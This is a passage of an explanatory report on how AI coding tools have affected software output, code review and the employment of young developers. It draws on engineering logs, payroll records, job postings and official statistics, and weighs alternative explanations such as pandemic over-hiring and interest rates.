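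Jellyfish also suggested that companies were cautious and used AI on bug backlogs and maintenance instead of new features. That would explain why the number of epics did not rise, but clearing a backlog should have raised the number of resolved issues.

The type of work changed little. In their earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton used a language model to label a sample of 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms, and trained a second model to label the rest. They called a task AI-exposed if it relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. Engineers completed more of these tasks within ten days after their firm adopted an assistant, and these tasks' share of their workload rose by one percentage point from 54%. Faster coding therefore led to slightly more coding and did not free engineers for planning or working with colleagues, at least while the tools were assistants.

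Issue counts don't measure whether customers valued the result. A company might use agents to build 10% more features that nobody uses, or put the same effort into one feature that doubles its sales.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company, which makes customer support software, got much more out of AI than the average firm in the Jellyfish data and changed how it reviewed code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineering staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

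The company almost reached the target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Very little changed when the order went out. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests once they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more, reaching about 50% after He and colleagues adjusted for company-wide changes over time. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger and included more features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

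AI hardly raised output in the company's older code, some of which dates from 2012. Most of the gain came in repositories created since 2022. Most large companies have a lot of old code, so they might gain less. He and colleagues regard the company's gain as an upper bound on what others could expect, given its unlimited budget and its enthusiasm for AI.

Reviewers at this company each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing a larger share of pull requests than people were, and people increasingly approved code without commenting. The company avoided the bottleneck partly by having software review code. The shares of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix after merging did not rise.

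This is the best evidence so far that a company can automate much of code review without obvious harm. But reversals only catch faults that someone notices and cares about. Developers who approve code without reading it closely might also understand less of the program, which would matter when something breaks. He and colleagues measured pull requests, which the company had made its target, so they cannot show whether customers received twice as much software.

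He and colleagues cite another single-company study, which compared weeks of heavy and light AI use among 16,223 Microsoft engineers. Engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks they used AI most. Some of that increase may be because engineers do more of everything in busy weeks, including using AI.

Reviews also seem to be getting laxer on public GitHub, though AI agents may not be the cause. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), people there review agent-written pull requests less often than human-written ones and merge them several times faster. But Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, along with 228 developers in projects without agents, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

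### Whether newer tools would change the result

Models released since March 2026, when the Jellyfish data end, could ease the bottleneck by writing code that needs fewer corrections and by reviewing code.

At the company with the doubling target, developers' gains grew mainly with practice and were not clearly larger after any of three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026. But the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose most steeply after Opus 4.5, and reached about 90%.

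AI code review has spread quickly. Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out over 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent. In *Code review bottlenecks*, the software company Assembled describes how it first let software approve pull requests that changed only tests, which made little difference because there were only a handful a week. It then had newer OpenAI and Anthropic models review low-risk changes independently of each other, and it says its changes to code review raised the number of pull requests it gets through. People still have to decide which changes are low-risk, and Assembled has reason to present its own system well.

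If such systems work at most firms, the 12% limit on output gains and the evidence of steady headcount will soon be out of date, because Chen and Stratton's results describe a period when people still did most of the reviewing.

### What engineering teams report to DORA

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year. It tracks throughput, which is how quickly and how often a team gets changes to users, and instability, which is how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, the 2024 survey of 3,000 people linked AI to slower delivery. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, concluded that AI now improves throughput but still increases instability.

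DORA's estimates compare people who use AI more with similar people who use it less, as RedMonk (2025) explains. Both groups report on their own teams, so they could share the optimism that METR found among developers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* instead uses records from companies that use its analytics software. Developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their organisations' overall delivery did not improve. That is closer to the Jellyfish result, though Faros AI also sells help with the problem it describes.

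Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, describes AI as an amplifier that strengthens teams that already work well and worsens the problems of those that do not. This could reconcile the studies. If AI helps companies with good automated tests but adds to the review queue at companies without them, the average effect across the 718 firms may be close to zero even though some firms gain a lot.

DORA returned to the subject in a 2026 report on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), gives the report's main figures: incidents per pull request rose by 242%, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. The first two figures cannot come from the same teams, because the number of pull requests would then have fallen by more than half. The second and third fit together better. If a team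 with 100 changes and five failures a month made 23% more changes and 6% of them failed, it would have about seven failures.

Each failure takes time from people who know the system, and few developers in Stack Overflow's survey reported using AI to troubleshoot live systems. An employer that cuts engineers because they are writing more code may therefore be cutting the people it needs to keep that code running.

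## Payroll records: the gap for young workers

Engineering logs record who writes code but rarely how old they are, so Chen and Stratton could not tell whether AI had reduced the number of young developers. Payroll records include each employee's year of birth, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have used them since August 2025 to follow younger and older workers separately.

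In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of that age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The researchers call these patterns descriptive and say they do not know how much of the gap AI caused.

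### The records and the exposure scores

ADP is the largest payroll provider in the United States, and the companies that use it employ over 26 million people. The Stanford researchers follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at companies that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Using the same companies throughout avoids counting a new ADP customer's existing staff as new hires. But it leaves out start-ups, and very few of the companies have fewer than ten employees.

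About 30% of the records have no job title, so the researchers fill in the occupation from the same person's earlier or later records where they can. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with the gaps filled and by 8% without.

The researchers measure each occupation's exposure to AI with scores that Eloundou and others published in 2024. For each task in a US government list of what occupations involve, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. The researchers then sort the occupations into five groups by score.

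The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and construction labourers. The scores measure how much time AI could save, not whether an employer could do without the worker. Chief executives, for example, are also in the most exposed fifth. GPT-4 generated these ratings before coding agents existed.

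### How the 19% is calculated

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 890 at the end, about 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those occupations had grown like the others.

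Nearly half of the shortfall of 210 comes from growth in less exposed jobs, not from a fall in exposed ones. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have had exposed jobs. A computing graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a restaurant reduces employment in one group and increases it in the other, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%. If AI had only moved young people from exposed to less exposed jobs, it would have lowered employment in exposed jobs by about 9%, not 19%.

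The gap has grown, but more slowly than the published headline figures suggest. The first version of the study reported 13%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16% in November 2025. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes affecting a whole company. The current measure does not make this adjustment, and it showed a gap of 15% in the data to July 2025.

The gap therefore grew by 15 percentage points in the first 32 months after ChatGPT's release and by about 4 in the next 11, so its growth did not speed up. Coding agents spread through software companies during those 11 months. If the agents had been replacing young workers in large numbers, the gap should have widened faster. But the figure covers all exposed occupations, most of which use agents less than software jobs do, and companies may take a year or more to change their hiring plans.

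The gap is also small compared with total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and 57% of those workers were in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the missing jobs would be about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Software developers by age

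Young software developers have fared worse than young people in jobs exposed to AI generally. In slides for a January 2026 conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. This figure measures the fall in the number of people employed, without comparing it with other jobs.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates the figures every month on a public dashboard. The July 2026 update shows that employment has fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for the rest. Customer service representatives follow a similar pattern, with declines up to age 30. Employment trends for stock clerks, whose job has low AI exposure, differ little by age. Among home health aides, the youngest have had the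 fastest employment growth.

A general slump in software would probably have reduced the number of older developers too. Instead their number grew, which suggests that employers still want developers but fewer beginners. It would probably also have grown if companies that had hired too many people stopped recruiting, since existing staff would stay and grow older.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

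Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether the gap came from fewer hires or more departures. They counted each worker-company pairing that began over a year as a hire and each that ended as a separation. Since 2022, both have become less common at all ages. Young workers in the least exposed occupations saw no bigger drop in separations than those in the most exposed ones, so departures cannot explain the gap. It came from hiring, since the hiring rates of the two groups moved apart after 2022.

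This agrees with Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced hiring without increasing departures. It also explains how the number of young developers could fall so far with few layoffs. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so a company that stopped hiring beginners at the start of that period would have had almost no developers under 26 by the end, even if it had fired nobody.

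Hiring has slowed across the economy, and some economists think this alone explains the trouble young people have had. *It's not going away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes the trouble to a labour market in which companies neither hire nor fire much. People in jobs exposed to AI often start work after college, at 22 or later, so a general hiring slowdown would reduce their numbers in the 22 to 25 group more than those of plumbers who started at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

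Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and the small differences did not follow a clear pattern by age. If the threat of replacement had weakened workers' bargaining position, pay in exposed jobs should have fallen behind. However, the records exclude bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of developers' pay at some technology companies.

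### Jobs where AI does the task

If AI caused the gap, the gap should be widest in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it. The researchers tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and by how people use it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task or keeps sending back errors for Claude to fix. It counts as complementary use if the user improves a draft together with Claude, learns from it or has it check finished work.

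Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30, and 1 or 2 points for people in their thirties. Complementary use was not clearly linked to employment growth among the young, but was linked to slightly faster growth among workers over 40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the same contrast between the two kinds of use.

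The researchers regard this as their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap. There is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would particularly affect young people in automated jobs. But the evidence depends on one company's customers and on Claude's own judgment of what they were doing. The main results also use the index from March 2025, so they explain hiring since 2022 by how people used Claude that month. The automation label can also be misleading for developers, because handing Claude a bug counts as automation even if the developer spends an hour checking the answer.

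### Codified and tacit knowledge

AI might affect beginners most because they bring mainly codified knowledge, which is written down and can be learned from courses, textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge is hard to write down, and people acquire it through practice, mentoring and experience. Language models learn mainly from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge.

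A new graduate in software knows a programming language, standard algorithms and how to read documentation. A developer with ten years at a bank also knows which old system fails at the end of the month, and which manager calls requests urgent when they can wait. AI lacked this kind of on-the-job knowledge in METR's first trial.

To test the idea, the researchers had a language model read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for how much it relies on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

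Only the result for experienced workers remains when the researchers control for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. Colleges largely teach codified knowledge, so the researchers cannot use the data to separate AI's effect on that knowledge from anything else that has happened to graduates. The explanation is also partly built into the scores, because the instructions to the model listed programming as an example of a codified skill.

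### Objections and the researchers' tests

Critics have proposed other explanations for the gap since the first version appeared, and the researchers have tested several of them. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers companies with records back to 2018.

| What the researchers allowed for | Difference in employment growth |
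|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −18 points |
| How common remote work is in the occupation | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (could be chance) |

**Technology companies.** The slump in technology, where companies hired too many people during the pandemic, cannot explain the gap for young workers in general. The researchers removed all computer occupations and, separately, all firms in information technology and computer systems design. On the larger sample of companies with records back to 2021, the difference was 19 points before either removal, 19 without the occupations and 17 without the firms. The slump could still explain much of the fall for young developers, because the test removes them from the data.

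Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argued that rising interest rates explained the gap better than AI. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work, so it is a weak test for software companies that had relied on low interest rates.

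Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argued that companies hire fewer juniors where people work from home, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. In their data, from online professional profiles and job advertisements, remote work explained most of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP records, but when they included both factors, the link with AI exposure got stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared.

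The two teams therefore disagree mainly because their data differ, and neither has shown that its data are better. The ADP analysis also compares each year with 2019, which may have been unusual. By its estimates, the junior share of new hires in exposed occupations was about as far below its 2019 level in 2018 as in 2022, and AI could not yet have affected hiring in either year. AI could therefore explain only the fall since 2022, which is smaller than the fall since 2019.

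Adjusting for degrees halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, which is the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. The researchers suggest that AI may affect jobs by replacing what people learn in college. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. But graduates who studied during the pandemic may also be less well prepared, in which case the adjustment corrects a real error. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

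In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, as would be expected if AI were the cause. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and the differences by exposure were much smaller. Most software developers have degrees, so for them an effect of AI is harder to distinguish from a poor job market for graduates.

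**Trends before ChatGPT.** Morgan Frank and others found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs pulled ahead by 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30 points. The researchers count the first 13 points of the fall as a return to normal, complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic level. A return to normal alone should have stopped at that level, but whatever was pushing exposed jobs down in 2021 and 2022 may have continued.

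According to the dashboard's notes, a February 2026 update with the broadest set of adjustments shows that the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and causes other than AI probably explain the earlier declines.

**National surveys.** In the ADP records, employment of young workers grew 13 points more slowly in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was only 2 points, which could be chance. Revised population estimates account for some of the difference between the two sources. Without the Bureau's adjustments to make the sample representative, the gap in the survey is about 5 points.

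The gap in professional, information and financial services is nearly the same in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration. The ADP sample also has more of its young workers in the sectors where the gap is wide. It is therefore a poor guide to the whole economy but a better one to software jobs, many of which are in the sectors where the two sources are close.

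Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used another national survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with other workers. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change the result. The findings could fit the payroll data, since a graduate who wanted to be a developer but works in a shop is not unemployed, but they make it harder to argue that AI had left large numbers of young people without any work.

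Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI may have fallen because their companies were doing badly. To check, the researchers compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. In August 2025 they found a fall in employment of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With newer data, better matching of job titles and the same selection of companies, the fall is about 5%, which could be due to chance. For the second most exposed fifth, it is still about 12%. The weaker 5% estimate is the one that covers software developers, who are in the most exposed fifth.

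The researchers compared states because ADP removes the companies' identities, which made it impossible to compare companies that adopted AI with those that did not. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. That is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but a technology slump could produce the same pattern, because heavy users of Claude probably live in states with many technology companies.

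In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they do not regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive. The age pattern and the link with automation are good reasons to think AI has had some effect. For developers in particular, the size of that effect is much less certain than the 19% figure implies.

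### Replacement or cost-cutting

The idea that AI is replacing beginners explains the pattern well. Beginners in software mostly do well-defined tasks such as fixing small bugs and writing tests, which AI does best, and the gap appears where people use AI to automate work. But payroll records show only whom a company employs, so they can't confirm that AI now does the beginners' work. The records would look the same if the employer had stopped hiring beginners because it expected AI to replace them, whether or not that expectation proved correct.

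AI washing cannot explain the gap, because companies rarely announce the jobs they decide not to fill. Braverman described employers saving money by giving routine work to cheaper staff, but here the number of cheaper staff is falling. This suggests that companies are giving the routine work to AI, as in the replacement account, giving it to senior staff, or leaving it undone.

If employers had mistakenly stopped hiring beginners, some would probably have started again as the work piled up, but the gap had not begun to close by June 2026. This is weak evidence for replacement, because a new developer often produces little in the first year and a company may not notice the loss until it needs people with three or four years' experience.

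### Where senior developers will come from

Developers acquire tacit knowledge by working, and the routine work they do early in their careers has traditionally helped pay for their training. Suppose a beginner costs a company $100,000 a year and does routine work worth $80,000. Training that person costs the company $20,000 a year. If an AI tool can do the same work for $10,000, the beginner saves the company only $10,000, and the cost of training rises to $90,000.

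A company can recover the cost of training a beginner only if the developer stays long enough, and a competitor can offer a higher salary as soon as the training is finished. Each company therefore has reason to hire experienced developers whom others have trained. If they all do so, too few beginners will get experience. This could happen even if every employer judges AI's abilities correctly, and sooner if they overestimate them.

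The shortage of experienced developers would take time to appear. If the number of people who start as developers stays a fifth lower, the industry will eventually have about a fifth fewer developers with ten years' experience, unless others join later or come from abroad. Falling enrolment in computing would reduce the number further. But 2022 was a peak year for hiring, so a drop of a fifth from that year may be closer to normal than it sounds.

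Whether companies will need the senior developers that today's beginners might have become depends on how capable AI gets. If Erdil and colleagues are right that it will eventually take over planning and coordination, companies may need fewer senior developers by the time a shortage would begin. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people must keep deciding what to build and checking the result, companies will need the experience that beginners are no longer getting. AI might also help beginners learn faster, though in Anthropic's trial, developers who had AI write their code learned less about that code.

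Payroll records should give some warning of a shortage of experienced workers. If the missing beginners are not hired later, the gap will move up the age groups as they grow older. In the sample going back to 2021, employment of people aged 26 to 30 already grew 7 points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the dashboard shows muted signs of a similar pattern up to age 34. A shortage should also raise experienced workers' pay. So far, starting pay has risen only slightly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs.

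## Job postings and official statistics, and the rival explanations

An employer that wants fewer developers advertises for fewer, so job postings show a fall in hiring before it changes the headcount in payroll records. Postings data also begin before ChatGPT's release, so they help to show whether the slump in software hiring began too early for AI to have caused it.

### Software postings on Indeed

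The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of US postings for software developers, set at 100 on 1 February 2020. By the first half of 2022, when companies were competing for staff, the index had more than doubled. By early 2025 it had fallen by more than two thirds from its peak.

Software job postings have since recovered a little. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found that they rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their early 2020 level, but postings for all jobs were back to about their early 2020 level.

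The size of the recovery depends on the starting date. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), which republishes the series, shows the index rising 9%, from 66.0 on 7 February 2025 to 72.1 on 1 May 2026. Claude Code came out a few weeks after the first date, near the low point of the series. Few companies used it in its first months, so it probably had little to do with the start of the recovery. Indeed Hiring Lab accepts that the timing does not prove causation but calls it "a coincidence that cannot be ignored".

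Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. That is close to their share of all software postings, which Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put at 69.3% in the first quarter of 2026, the highest of any field, compared with about 14% for all jobs. If both figures use the same definition of a senior role, senior postings grew by about 14% over the year and other software postings by about 13%. The 71% figure therefore doesn't show that employers turned against beginners during the recovery, which kept the mix almost as it was but did not restore the entry-level jobs that had already gone.

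Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI somewhere. It also reported that Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, saw demand growing fastest in the sectors most exposed to AI. Some of these will be new jobs, such as building AI features into a product, but others may be ordinary developer jobs with a new title.

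Indeed's data show a similar reversal in other office jobs. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the fall began before ChatGPT's release. In the last year of that period, postings recovered most in the most exposed occupations. That could mean AI now creates more demand for these workers than it removes, but postings that fall most in a slump often rise most afterwards, whatever caused the slump.

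Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. One advertisement can fill ten jobs or none, and large technology companies find many of their developers through their own websites and referrals. Even so, the series is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that AI is replacing developers, because software postings fell fastest when AI tools could only complete lines of code and rose when agents could write whole features.

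### Programmers and software developers in the official count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers separately from software developers. It describes developers as designing the software and creating flow charts that help programmers write the code. Its annual estimates, which include the self-employed, show employment in the two occupations moving in opposite directions.

| US employment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022–24 |
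|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 147,000 | 139,000 | 121,000 | −18% |
| Software developers | 1,595,000 | 1,692,000 | 1,694,000 | +6% |

The number of programmers was falling faster before ChatGPT than after it. The Bureau counted about 250,000 in 2018, and the number fell by about 12% a year over the next four years, then by about 9% a year in the two years after ChatGPT's release. AI may have replaced some programmers between 2022 and 2024, but this record does not support the view that it has taken over the writing of code and left the design to people.

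Job titles explain part of the difference. Companies have increasingly expected the person who designs a feature to write the code for it too, and they call that person a developer or an engineer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some programmers become software developers with experience. Such a promotion lowers the count of programmers and raises the count of developers, even if the person still writes code all day. If the entire decline of 26,000 programmers came from these promotions, it would explain about a quarter of the growth in developers.

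The Bureau expects employment in the two occupations to keep diverging. Wagedex's *Software developers*, a compilation of the Bureau's newest projections, shows employment of programmers falling 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, with about 4,400 openings a year, while employment of software testers grows 5.7%. For software developers, the Bureau projected 26% growth in its 2022–32 round and 16% in its 2024–34 round. It still expects the occupation to grow, but more slowly than it did before coding tools spread.

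The number of software developers hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, even though job postings were far below their peak. If five of a company's 100 developers leave in a year, it needs only five hires to stay the same size, so postings can fall sharply without total employment falling much. The official counts are therefore a poor guide to what has happened to people looking for a first job.

### Junior staff at companies that adopt AI

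Economists have long used the term "skill-biased technological change" for technology that increases demand for educated workers relative to others. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) adapted the term to describe technology that favours experienced workers over beginners. The May 2026 version of their study combines LinkedIn résumés of 65 million people at 281,111 US firms with nearly 200 million job postings.

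The study counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. A search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" found about 603,000 postings, and a language model classified 131,845 of them as this kind of job. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

From 2015 to 2022, the number of junior employees followed the same trend at firms that later adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. The number of senior employees kept growing as before. At the adopters, the fall was concentrated in the junior jobs most exposed to AI.

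Nearly all of the fall came from hiring. Each quarter, adopters hired about four fewer juniors than they otherwise would have, and about one fewer junior departed. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80% reduction in hiring, because firms in the study hired about five juniors a quarter on average before 2023. But that average covers all firms. Adopters are five times as large as the rest and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer is a reduction of about 25%. That is close to the 29% fall in technical hiring that Raymond and Dillon estimated for Copilot, although Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé study covers all kinds of job.

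Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, which is odd because few of them had adopted AI by then. Until then only about 30 firms a month had posted their first AI vacancy, and the main comparison counts a firm as an adopter from the start even if it posted its first one in 2025. When Hosseini and Lichtinger dated each firm's adoption by its first AI vacancy, junior employment began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no difference beforehand. This second comparison is the stronger evidence that adoption itself matters.

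Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies cut back on juniors in early 2023 because they expected AI to do the work later. Their study cannot test this directly. If they are right, much of the early decline came from employers' expectations, which is closer to the cost-cutting account than to replacement. They point out that the decline could then reverse if companies had expected too much of AI.

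They also compared the tasks named in postings before and after ChatGPT. At adopting firms, tasks exposed to AI became less common in postings for juniors but not in postings for seniors. The result for juniors is borderline statistically significant. There was no sign that juniors took over seniors' work in exchange, a shift one would expect if AI mainly helped beginners do harder things.

### Census records and the wider economy

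Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, looked for the same pattern in Census Bureau records, which link workers to their employers and do not depend on who uses LinkedIn or a particular payroll provider. In the 20% of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

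The cause was again a drop in hiring, which began immediately after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was measured against a smaller number of young workers. If a firm's young staff shrinks from 100 to 80 and its yearly hires of young people fall from 30 to 24, its hiring rate stays at 30%. Tucker also found some evidence that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, too early for AI tools to be the cause, though the sudden drop in hiring coincided with ChatGPT's release.

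Tucker's result supports the Stanford payroll study, which found a gap of 19% by June 2026, but the two measure slightly different things. Tucker compared industries and the Stanford study compared occupations, so his exposed group includes receptionists at software companies and leaves out many developers at retailers.

Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), followed new graduates by subject. Those with the degrees most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first, and their earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Part of the loss appears only in pay, which may help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026.

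Any effect is harder to see in a wider group. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth in 2005–19. There were about 31.9 million such jobs instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report concludes that companies never hired the missing workers.

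The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. An ageing population or lower immigration could slow that growth without AI, and the report also names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Its figure for beginners is smaller. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–26, and it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

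Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, asked whether Americans were moving between occupations unusually fast. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, there should be fewer people in the jobs it does best. They reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* that people who lost jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer either. The Budget Lab reached much the same conclusion in a summer update, covered in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

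These tests could not detect what the payroll and résumé studies found. Software developers are about 1% of US workers, so if AI had removed a tenth of their jobs, the mix of occupations would have changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The figures on length of unemployment also leave out graduates who never got a first developer job, because they had no exposed job to lose. The Budget Lab's results are good evidence against mass displacement across the economy, but weak evidence about software.

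### Other countries

If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, it should do so outside the United States too. In Sweden, employers more exposed to AI hired far fewer people aged 22 to 25, while departures changed only about a quarter as much, according to evidence described in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago. The résumé study found almost the same proportion in the United States. But Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss staff, so employers there would cut hiring first after any shock. A policy brief by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar findings for young workers in Britain, beginning in 2022.

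By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark by 2024, and could rule out changes of more than about 1%. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Its main estimates concern people who already had jobs, whom the American studies also find largely unaffected, and it ended before coding agents spread.

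Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in four of six large economies, the exceptions being Germany and France. The rise was more consistent in English-speaking countries, which Indeed Hiring Lab suggests may have adopted AI agents earlier. The American recovery therefore probably did not have purely domestic causes.

### Over-hiring

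Several other changes affected American software companies in the same years as AI, and each should have affected the timing of the slump differently. Job postings began to fall in the first half of 2022 and reached their lowest point in early 2025.

| Explanation | When hiring should fall | When it should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | From 2022 | Once the surplus staff have left |
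| Higher interest rates | From March 2022 | After cuts began in September 2024 |
| Tax rule on software costs | From 2022, and more in 2023 | After the change of July 2025 |
| Offshoring | Gradually, over many years | Not necessarily at all |
| AI doing developers' work | After late 2022, faster as tools improve | Only if cheaper software raises demand enough |

Over-hiring best fits the start of the fall in postings. Companies that had recruited for a pandemic boom in online services found in 2022 that they had too many people. The Indeed index fell from a peak of more than 200 to a low of a little over 60. At least 100 points of that fall, or nearly three quarters, only took postings back to their early 2020 level, and that part can be explained without AI.

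The rest of the fall took software postings below their old level, while postings for all jobs stayed near theirs. A surplus of staff can cause this too. Suppose a company employs 130 developers and needs 110. If 10% of them leave each year, it can go about 19 months without hiring anyone. If only 5% leave, because other jobs are scarce, it can go more than three years. Over-hiring could therefore account for a low point as late as 2025, but it becomes a weaker explanation with every year that postings stay below normal.

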